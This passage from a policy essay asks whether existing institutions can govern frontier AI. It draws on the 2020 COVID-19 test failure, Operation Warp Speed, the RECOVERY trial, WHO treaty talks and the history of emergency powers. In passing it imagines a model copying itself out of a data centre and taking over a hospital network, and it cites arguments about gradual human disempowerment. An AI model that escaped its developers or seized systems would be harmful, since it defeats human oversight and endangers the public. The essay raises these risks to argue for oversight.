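Wartime restraint differs from limits on AI in its effect on the country's position against its rivals, and this difference is harder to answer. Copper that Americans gave up in 1942 could go into shells, so restraint at home made the country stronger against Germany and Japan. Opponents of limits on AI say that holding back American developers would instead help China. Supporters can reply that a model nobody can control would not benefit the country that built it. But a president would have to win that argument before restraining the industry. Even in the summer of 1941, with much of Europe already under occupation, Roosevelt was reluctant to ask Americans to give up new cars.

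## Pandemic response from 2020

In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was responsible for one of the worst failures of the COVID-19 response and one of its greatest successes. In February two of its agencies left most American public health laboratories without a working test for nearly three weeks. In December, eleven months after China published the virus's genome, Americans began to receive vaccines the department had helped develop and buy. The pandemic is a good test of premise 3 because the department's results varied enormously even though nobody had reformed it in between.

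### One test for the whole country

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, usually develops the first American test for a new disease and sends kits to state and local laboratories. In January 2020, the CDC gave this job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of about $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory had no procedures for making test kits, so its lead scientist had to write them while making the kit. The scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time.

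The laboratory needed genetic material from the virus to check the test, but it had no samples. Outside manufacturers could not help for at least two weeks. Under pressure to hurry, a second CDC laboratory made synthetic viral material in the same space as the chemicals that detect it. The laboratory normally kept these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in a kit can make a healthy person's sample look infected. Staff also used four different versions of the quality-control instructions, and the CDC shipped kits before it finished checking them.

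Laboratories soon reported that they could not get the kits to work. CDC scientists later blamed contamination and a possible design flaw, although a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who visited in February had found the design sound.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | China publishes the virus's genome |
| 4 February | FDA authorises the CDC's test |
| 10 February | CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have problems with it |
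| 21 February | CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using it |
| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories leave out one faulty component |
| 28 February | CDC has distributed a working kit |
| 29 February | FDA authorises a second test, from New York State, and relaxes its rules |

The FDA, which also belongs to HHS, made the failure worse because it had authorised no substitute. On 4 February the health secretary declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of new tests, which let the FDA authorise them on less evidence than usual. The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it also led the FDA to expect hospital and university laboratories to obtain emergency authorisation for tests of their own design, which they had normally been free to run without it.

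Applicants had to show that their tests worked, but many had trouble getting the samples they needed to do so. In a survey for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), 173 of the 226 developers that had tried to get suitable samples said it was at least somewhat difficult. Many laboratories didn't know that they could apply.

The FDA was also slow to notice the shortage. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that used the tests, and it assumed that dozens of laboratories were using the CDC's kit until it learned otherwise from the news. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that the seven working laboratories and its own facilities in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

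Testing grew quickly once the FDA let qualified laboratories check their own tests and start using them before applying for authorisation. Seven laboratories had taken up the offer within a week, and 245 had by 11 May. By the third week of March, private manufacturers working under the CDC's authorisation had released more than 10 million tests. The looser rules also let some poor tests reach the market, and the FDA had to act against them later.

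Eighteen days passed between the first report of trouble with the test kit and a working version. If infections double every four days, they multiply more than twentyfold in that time. More tests would not have prevented all of those infections, but without them officials could not see where the virus was spreading.

A slow and careful regulator was only part of the problem. The FDA had reviewed the CDC's application in a day. The CDC had the mandate and the authority, but it gave the job to a laboratory without the capacity, and the US government had no plan for the CDC's test failing. South Korea did have one, because a test shortage during a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus had led it to create an emergency procedure for approving commercial kits. Its officials met test makers on 27 January 2020 and approved the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the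 CDC's.

### How Operation Warp Speed worked

On 15 May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department. Its goal was to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The two departments worked under a memorandum of understanding. HHS knew about vaccines, and the Defense Department had contracting staff and experience moving supplies. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the operation with an Army general, Gustave Perna.

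Operation Warp Speed began by backing six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not make them all fail. The CDC, by contrast, had relied on one test. If each vaccine had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 98 percent. The true figure was probably lower, since vaccines against the same virus can fail for the same reason.

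The government then ordered doses before anyone knew whether they would work. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes the different terms Pfizer and Moderna received. Pfizer agreed in July 2020 to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, and would be paid only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and the doses had arrived. Moderna, which had less money of its own, received $430 million in April for clinical trials and other development. In August it won a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, paid as it reached agreed milestones, plus another $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021.

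Moderna and the four other companies that took development money let officials into their factories to watch production. Pfizer took no development money and did not have to let them in. A government that pays for AI development or buys large amounts of AI could likewise require access for its testers in the contract, without waiting for a statute.

Early government payments let companies manufacture vaccines during the clinical trials. Companies normally wait for the results, because they would otherwise risk making millions of doses they would have to throw away. The government took on much of that risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, less than 1 percent of the $2 trillion relief package that Congress had passed in March. Even several failed vaccines would have cost far less than a few more months of the pandemic.

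Officials also cleared bottlenecks in production. They gave 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, had Army engineers oversee the expansion of factories, and asked for 16 military staff to check quality at two plants until the operators could hire their own. But by March 2021 the partnership was warning that these priority orders were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine.

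The next step was emergency use authorisation, which requires a reasonable belief that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is a lower standard than for a full licence, but for COVID-19 vaccines the FDA went further and required clear results from a large trial. In October 2020, after a delay by the White House, it published guidance calling for about two months of safety data after vaccination, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, after trials in which each was about 95 percent effective.

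Finally, a declaration by the health secretary barred people who suffered side effects from suing the manufacturers or the clinics, except for wilful misconduct. They could instead apply to a federal compensation fund, which has paid only a small fraction of applicants. Protection from lawsuits made sense for a product the government wanted made quickly and in huge quantities. It would be a poor model for frontier AI, where the fear of having to pay damages is one of the few existing reasons for developers to be careful.

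### Promised and delivered

Vaccination began on 14 December 2020, seven months after the announcement. No earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly. Doses arrived more slowly than officials had promised. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of the 300 million goal and a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were to supply by the end of March. Production then accelerated, and by 29 March the total was 226 million, including doses of a third vaccine, from Janssen.

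By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, of which clinics had given 147.8 million. State and local officials told GAO that they often didn't know how many doses were coming or when. Some local health departments had taken no part in federal planning. Before vaccination started, the CDC had made about $340 million available to prepare for it, less than 3 percent of what the government committed to the vaccines themselves. The last $140 million was due the day after the first injections.

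Some of the money went to vaccines that Americans could not use at the time. In early April 2021 the government had contracts for 1.2 billion doses, but 500 million of them were to come from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorised vaccine in the United States. Backing several vaccines carried that risk, but it was still worth doing.

It is less clear how much credit the operation deserves for the first vaccine. Pfizer paid for development itself, and its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. The American order guaranteed them a large customer, but they would probably have produced a vaccine without it. The case for crediting the operation is stronger with Moderna, which needed public money to run its trials and build up production.

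### Powers from 2004, 2005 and 2006

Operation Warp Speed had new leaders and its own staff, but it acted through two existing departments and their contracts. People sometimes cite it as proof that a government can do something extraordinary without a new agency or a new law, and they are nearly right about the agency.

No statute created Operation Warp Speed, and the main legal powers behind it were at least fourteen years old. But it could not have paid for vaccines on the scale it did without the five relief laws Congress passed in 2020. The largest, the CARES Act, also lifted a limit on the flexible contracts HHS could use during an emergency.

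| Power | Statute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders ahead of others | Defense Production Act, 1950 | Korean War |
| Authorise unlicensed products in an emergency | Project BioShield Act, 2004 | Anthrax letters of 2001 |
| Protect makers of emergency products from lawsuits | Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, 2005 | Fear of a bird flu pandemic |
| Fund and buy medicines through a dedicated HHS office | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, 2006 | Bird flu and Hurricane Katrina |

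Emergency authorisation was probably the most valuable of these powers. The FDA did not fully license Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021, more than eight months after authorising it. Without the 2004 law the FDA would no doubt have licensed it faster, but millions of people would still have waited longer for their first dose. The FDA had used the power before 2020, for example against Zika in 2016, so its staff already had some experience with the procedure.

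In 2013, years before the pandemic, a Defense Department agency had also given Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to work on its vaccine technology.

Warp Speed therefore supports premise 3, provided someone has prepared the institutions. Its success is evidence for acting through existing agencies in a crisis and for giving them the right powers beforehand. The second lesson is easy to miss because the preparation looked unimportant for fifteen years.

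The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 is a fair example of emergency action without such preparation. The 2004 law sets out who declares an emergency, what evidence a product needs and how an authorisation ends, whereas officials had no comparable rules for an unsafe AI model. But the 2004 law caused trouble with tests in February 2020, so having a power in advance does not guarantee officials will use it well.

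### Britain's taskforce and the RECOVERY trial

Britain also combined new and existing institutions. In April 2020 the government set up a Vaccine Taskforce inside its business department, and in May it appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialised in drug companies, to chair it. By early December the taskforce had contracts for 267 million doses of five vaccines. The medicines regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December under regulations from 2012, and the National Health Service (NHS) gave the first dose six days later, almost a week before the United States did.

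Ministers said the Vaccine Taskforce was the template for the 2023 taskforce on AI models, now the AI Security Institute. The Vaccine Taskforce had little need to compel companies because it could offer them large orders, but the institute has no orders of that size to offer.

The RECOVERY trial used an even older institution, the NHS. In early 2020, doctors were giving COVID-19 patients many drugs without knowing which ones helped. Researchers at Oxford University designed a trial simple enough for overworked hospital staff to run. Staff entered a few details online, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020. Within three months, more than 11,000 others had joined at over 170 NHS hospitals.

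On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those who did not. The drug helped patients on oxygen too, but not those with milder illness. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump had promoted, did not reduce deaths.

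A small team could do this because it did not have to build a hospital network. The NHS already covered the country, its records let researchers follow patients without many extra visits, and a national research body founded in 2006 had placed research nurses in its hospitals. The NHS had many faults, including staff shortages and long waiting lists, but it did the few things the researchers needed well.

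### Five years of treaty talks

Governments took much longer to agree on rules for the next pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. The negotiators put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products that companies make from them. States can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and sixty must then ratify it.

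Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that the main dispute is over a demand by African states and others that their right to vaccines and drugs have the same force as companies' access to pathogens. The African group has proposed a model that would require manufacturers to sign a contract to share benefits before seeing the data. The group says a system with "access by design and benefit by convenience" will not earn the trust of countries that provide the material. These countries have less bargaining power if companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere.

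In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagreed in November, telling negotiators, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time."

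After two more weeks of talks, a co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). States now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they succeed, the text will have taken almost five and a half years, and states will still have to ratify it.

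The International Health Regulations, an older WHO treaty on reporting outbreaks, are a closer comparison for the new pandemic agreement than Warp Speed, which needed the consent of only two departments and the companies it paid. States adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024, after about two years of work, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments were more modest than the new agreement. They were also quicker because they bind every state that does not reject them, whereas a new treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

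### Krakovna, Shah and the lesson for AI

In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the pandemic was bad news even for people who expected AI to advance gradually. Gradual progress is supposed to be safer because institutions can learn from smaller problems, act on warnings and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna thought governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and wasted most of them. They had seen SARS in 2003, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but in March many people were still comparing it to flu.

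Krakovna added that a pandemic is a well-known danger with visible victims. If governments failed to take cheap precautions against one, they would probably do worse against a danger that is harder to picture.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response had been poor but doubted it was a good guide to AI. He thought the pandemic had posed many new problems at once, whereas decisions about AI would be spread over a longer period. People could also prevent AI accidents altogether, which is rarely possible with a new virus. In the same discussion he suggested that institutions might try terrible policies, notice that they were terrible and fix them.

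The testing failure fits that last description, as well as Shah's reluctance to blame disasters on the irrationality of small groups who work on a problem full time. The CDC's scientists worked around the clock but lacked staff, space and a reliable way to check their work. Another participant was more cynical and expected any AI regulator to justify its existence by using the one tool it knew. The FDA's initial insistence on authorising every laboratory's test resembles that behaviour, but the agency dropped the requirement within weeks when the evidence went against it.

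Shah's optimism had limits. He was prepared to defend the claim that, with gradual progress, the probability of extinction was below 80 percent and probably below 50 percent. He reasoned that people could agree not to build powerful AI if it proved impossible to make safe.

His point about time is now less convincing. An 18-day delay matters less for AI than for a virus whose cases double every four days, but institutions may have only a few years, in which they will have to deal with several new problems. Prevention also requires every leading developer to take part. New Zealand protected itself from COVID-19 by closing its border while other countries let the virus spread. Closing a border would not protect a country from a dangerous model whose weights a foreign company had published.

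Krakovna wrote two weeks after Warp Speed launched and before RECOVERY's first results, so she could not consider the best evidence for existing institutions. That evidence complicates her argument about familiar dangers. Governments did neglect some obvious precautions, but Congress had passed the emergency laws because it already feared germ warfare and bird flu. A known kind of threat is easier to prepare for, so the vaccine programme may make existing institutions look more capable than they will be with AI.

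The record on learning is mixed. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics*, three agencies had set up a joint task force on emergency tests because of lessons from earlier outbreaks. It helped laboratories use new tests properly but did not prevent the CDC's failure. After the 2009 flu pandemic, GAO found that the government had lost credibility when vaccine arrived later than the public expected. Officials repeated the mistake in the winter of 2020–21.

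Institutions can learn from a small disaster if they have time. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and Congress passed the emergency authorisation law 34 months after the first letter was posted. At that pace, Congress would pass a law prompted by the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in May 2029.

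## Whether stopgaps help or hinder later reform

Most of what American governments have done about frontier AI so far looks temporary: voluntary accords, state laws that Congress may override, and old powers that officials have stretched to cover it. Premise 4 is that such stopgaps do not block better institutions. This premise matters most if the window is long, because under the timing model, less delay to those institutions is then acceptable.

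### Path dependence

Early institutional choices tend to make later alternatives harder to adopt. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, attributes this to increasing returns, meaning that each step down a path makes another step in the same direction more attractive. His example is an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Almost any final mixture is possible, but early draws affect it far more than late ones. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, another red draw raises the expected share by only half a percentage point.

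A stopgap law can make later reform harder because people invest in complying with it. If Congress required a particular safety standard, developers would hire staff who knew it, auditors would train in it, and insurers would use it to set premiums. A later standard would then have to be enough of an improvement to justify writing off that investment.

Pierson thinks bad choices last longer in politics than in markets. A better law needs a majority all at once, whereas a better product can win customers one at a time. Politicians often think only as far ahead as the next election, and constitutions are designed to make change difficult. People who gain authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Change is still possible. Pierson cites a study of forty large American associations founded before 1900. Ten were still above the study's size threshold a century or more later,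 which is impressive, but the other thirty were not.

### Layering, conversion and drift

Institutions can also change a great deal without anyone abolishing them. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe several ways this happens:

- **Layering** adds new rules to old ones. A legislature might keep its neighbourhood schools but add vouchers for use elsewhere, which could gradually undermine the old system and its funding.
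- **Conversion** puts existing rules to a new purpose. The YMCA's leaders turned a mainly religious body into a broader community organisation.
- **Drift** occurs when the rules stay the same but their effect changes with the world around them. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by neglecting to give growing cities more seats in parliament.

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was an attempt at conversion. California's frontier law is open to drift because it relies on a computing threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, the law will cover fewer of them even if no one votes to weaken it.

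Mahoney and Thelen expect reformers to rely on layering, which means adding new rules to existing ones, where opponents can easily veto a replacement and officials have little discretion over the existing rules. Bills can be blocked at many points in Congress, so a weak federal AI law would probably stay on the books, and its critics would have to add to it rather than replace it. Drift would favour those who wanted less regulation, because they would only have to block updates as the technology changed.

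### How a stopgap can block reform

American health insurance is an example of a temporary arrangement that became very hard to replace. In 1942 Congress authorised limits on wages but exempted insurance benefits, so employers who were short of workers offered health cover instead of higher pay. The insurance outlasted the wage controls, and in 1954 Congress wrote its tax advantage into law. Insurers, employers and many unions then had an interest in keeping it, and insured workers had less reason to want a national scheme. About half of Americans still get their insurance through an employer.

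AI stopgaps will create defenders too. Once Illinois requires yearly audits, audit firms will have a new source of income. They will probably oppose repeal, which would help the law survive, but they may also oppose a government inspectorate that would do the audits instead.

A weak law can also use up a political opportunity. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change requires a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. He called the brief periods when all three coincide policy windows. (These are much shorter than the window in premise 1, which may contain several of them.) A policy window can close because politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little. After a serious AI accident, Congress might pass a reporting law in the first month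 and be unwilling to consider a licensing bill in the sixth.

It is hard to tell whether stopgaps have already hindered AI reform. Congress passed no frontier AI law in the three years after companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, but it hadn't passed any before then either.

### How a stopgap can lead to reform

In 1964 Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to address workplace discrimination. The proposal nearly failed, and its opponents kept the new commission weak. It could investigate complaints and try to settle them but could not sue private employers. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, this turned a weak rule into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. In 1972 Congress gave the commission the power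 to sue.

A stronger commission had little chance in 1964, so the weak one probably delayed nothing. Its work also gave Congress eight years of evidence about what was missing. But eight years would be too long for AI if the window lasts five years.

An AI stopgap could teach legislators in the same way. Suppose California's emergency office received thirty incident reports in a year and could not tell which were serious. Legislators would learn that the office needed technical staff, and they could use the thirty cases to help decide what a better law should require. The people who handled the reports could work for whatever body came next.

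Preparation of this kind matters most if reform comes in bursts. Watney, who runs public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI policy to follow that pattern. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he gives the example of Sputnik. Within a year of the Soviet launch, the United States had created NASA, the defence research agency now called DARPA, and a large education programme. Watney wants proposals and draft legislation ready before the next burst, because he fears that legislators will otherwise choose from "panic, symbolic legislation, industry-written rules" and whatever else is lying around. A stopgap passed in a quiet year therefore has an advantage over one passed after a disaster, because it doesn't use up an opportunity for major reform and may help legislators make better use of the next one.

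The content of the stopgap probably matters even more. Wartime health insurance gave millions of people a benefit they could lose, whereas the employment commission mostly produced cases, experience and dissatisfied complainants. By that standard, a duty to report accidents is a fairly safe AI stopgap. A federal law that shielded developers from lawsuits, or overrode state laws in exchange for light duties, would be much riskier because developers would fight to keep the privilege long after the duties were out of date.

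### Do crisis powers outlast the crisis?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. It expands in a war or a depression, then shrinks when the crisis ends, but not to its earlier size. If he was right, any emergency power over AI should be treated as permanent from the start.

Many emergency bodies close once the emergency ends. President Wilson dissolved the War Industries Board within two months of the 1918 armistice. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, the Office of Price Administration in 1947, and Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development at the end of that year. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to between 11 and 12 percent by 1948.

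Higgs did not claim that every agency survives, and some wartime measures did last. Employers still deduct federal income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943. A small number of New York flats still have rent controls dating from the same year.

National emergencies are stronger evidence for the ratchet. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, including one from the 1933 banking crisis. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. More than forty are now in force, most of them used for economic sanctions.

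Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, it has needed either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border but failed to override his veto. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with President Biden's signature.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticised the ratchet argument in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), doubting that anyone had identified a mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but not shrink. The record supports them in that not all such powers last, but it also suggests a mechanism by which some do. Voters resented rationing and the war agencies were expensive, so there was pressure to close them. Sanctions emergencies have little effect on most Americans, and the president can renew them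 alone. An emergency power over a handful of AI companies would resemble sanctions more than rationing, since few voters would notice it.

### Posner and Vermeule's case for the executive

Posner and Vermeule went further in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which opens, "When national emergencies strike, the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer" (quoted in Fisher 2007, *Online Symposium*). They thought this was desirable as well as true. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they argued that the president is on average better at national security decisions than legislators or judges and can act faster. When he does go wrong, there is little reason to expect that legislators or judges would make things better by intervening.

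*Foolish Deference*, a critical book review from the Brennan Center, lists three objections that the book rejects: that panic drives emergency measures, that an elected majority will make minorities bear the burden, and that powers, once expanded, are not scaled back. Fisher, a specialist on presidential war powers, largely accepted the book's description of what happens but was less confident about its thesis. Doubters can point to *Korematsu*, in which the Supreme Court deferred to a government that was withholding evidence.

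Their argument is strong for AI, since nobody would want to wait for a hearing while a model copied itself out of a data centre. But how competently presidents act on average is a poor test if a single abuse could be permanent, and AI makes that more likely. Emergency powers have receded in the past partly because presidents needed other people's cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government has to avoid antagonising them too much. Automated forces and surveillance would weaken both restraints. A president who used an emergency to take control of the most capable models might therefore be much harder to dislodge than one who took control of the steel industry.

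Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns against making the executive branch solely responsible for AI oversight. It proposes giving Congress its own technical advisers, as it had from 1972 until 1995, and possibly funding experts whom state attorneys general could consult. This would also slow down a well-meaning president, a drawback the essay accepts. The delay seems reasonable for most decisions, though not in the first few days of a genuine emergency.

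### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a kind of stopgap that they hope will avoid both lock-in and abuse. Governments would build the ability to regulate now and put off heavy rules until they knew more. The case rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, is a real possibility within ten years.
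2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage its risks.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The first task is to collect information. Companies would publish ordinary facts about their safety practices and report sensitive ones confidentially to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check both. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also hire more experts, test more models and set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft.

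Winter and Bullock expect these measures to burden companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule drafted under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Their proposal is "radical" in how much it would have governments spend. They would fund a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless, because a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would be worth far more than the money.

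They also want regulators to be able to update definitions without a new statute. If SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had become law, its threshold would have been nearly obsolete almost at once. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system.

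Libertarians such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise leave safety to voluntary standards. They could object that an agency with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that a government caught unprepared is likely to regulate clumsily. They also rely on Congress and the White House to prevent abuse. That is a good answer for testing staff, who can't do much harm by knowing how a model works, but it is less reassuring for confidential reports, because a vindictive administration could use them to choose a target and the White House is supposed to be one of the safeguards.

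Supporters of a precautionary approach object that these measures do too little. They want governments to ban frontier development, or require a licence for it, until companies can show that their models are safe. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall danger if authoritarian states carried on, and that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This record is weak evidence about extinction, since people can look back only on the technologies they survived. More convincingly, Winter and Bullock argue that a ban has little chance of passing soon, and that its supporters would still benefit from a government that understood the models it might later have to stop.

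### When to use the option

Governments can lose some options by not using them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) identifies the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely causes if governments later find it difficult or impossible to restrain AI. A testing team can't reverse any of these. Keeping rules light can therefore mean losing options. A ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would burden some developers, but it would preserve the option to restrict access to those models, which governments could not recover once the weights were public.

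Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which legislators write in advance to take effect when a specified condition is met. For example, a law could require a licence once a model could take over a hospital network without human help. This avoids a new vote in the middle of a crisis, but someone has to choose the condition and measure whether it has been met.

Suppose a year of strict rules would cost society $100 billion in delayed benefits, and losing the last chance to restrain AI would cost $10 trillion. Governments should then act once the chance of losing it in the coming year exceeds 1 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to distinguish half a percent from 2 percent, which makes it hard to decide when to act. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come, and therefore recommends caution.

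A government may also lack the authority to use an option it has. The American testing centre cannot stop a release, so Congress would have to grant that power in advance, perhaps with an if-then rule. But Winter and Bullock chose to leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because presidents might abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials took or threatened some of the steps a government might need in a real emergency. Their case for what to build first is convincing, but it leaves the powers that are hardest to grant for later.

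### Will AI weaken the institutions themselves?

Existing institutions may become less reliable as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from companies' AI profits, ordinary people could lose influence even while elections continued. One part of society could not be relied on to correct another, because AI companies would use their wealth to influence both politics and culture.

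*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if the assumption is right, the argument does not favour new institutions over old ones, because an AI regulator that opened in 2030 would depend on the same treasury, courts and police. The argument is a reason to act while voters and officials still have influence, and to avoid stopgaps that will work only if they keep that influence for decades.

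A related objection is that the law has the wrong categories. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems no longer act merely as tools and that policy should treat them as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, states and companies, though they don't claim that AI is a person. Their point is that courts and agencies expect a human official to have made each decision and to be able to explain it.

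Two British cases ended differently. In 2020 an algorithm assigned grades to pupils whose exams had been cancelled, and marked down many from disadvantaged schools. Ministers abandoned it within days of the results. Another system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest its decisions. The government paused only parts of it. Existing institutions could correct an AI system's mistakes when the victims were visible and knew whom to blame. The benefits case suggests that agencies need to give people a clear right of appeal more urgently than they need a new theory of what AI is.

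AI might also make institutions better. Casper, an AI safety researcher, describes safety as a never-ending institutional struggle, but a commenter replied to his essay that systems much smarter than people would solve most of today's coordination problems. Caputo (2025) writes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that AI will probably someday design better governance institutions than people can. He would still limit what people delegate to AI, because they may not understand its decisions or know whose interests those decisions serve.

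Faster design would do little for premise 2, since design is only part of the lead time. If AI had halved the year between the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute and its opening, the bureau's lead time would have fallen only from 31 months to 25, because senators would still have had to agree.

### Safeguards for a stopgap

Caputo bases his limits on administrative law, which Congress and the courts use to control agencies that know more than they do. Judges who can't assess a technical decision can still check that officials gave their real reasons, considered the evidence and answered public comments. Legislators could attach similar safeguards to an AI stopgap, whether people or AI systems administer it.

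| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A temporary power becoming permanent | Deadlock can end a useful power |
| Published reasons | Arbitrary or vindictive orders | Some evidence may have to stay secret |
| Court review | Officials exceeding their powers | Judges may defer or take too long |
| Fixed review points | Drift as the technology changes | Legislators may ignore the review |

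How well an expiry date works depends on who can extend it. The national emergencies law lets the president renew his own powers, and many of these powers have lasted for decades. Congress had to vote to continue a surveillance power in the Patriot Act of 2001, and it did so several times before letting the power lapse in March 2020. Review points also need consequences for skipping the review. The emergencies law requires Congress to consider each emergency every six months, but Congress ignored that duty for decades.

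Officials can also defeat a law by doing nothing. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees take a complaint to federal court if the Labor Department fails to decide it within 180 days. Asterisk recommends this remedy as a model. A hostile department could still issue a hasty rejection, but it would have to put its position on record.

Deadlock makes it especially important whether a stopgap expires or continues by default. If a stopgap expires after three years and its successor needs four, neither will be in force for a year. Congress could avoid this by setting different defaults for different powers. A duty to report accidents could continue until Congress repealed it, with a review every year, because an unnecessary report does little harm. A power to shut down a model could expire after a few months unless Congress voted to keep it.
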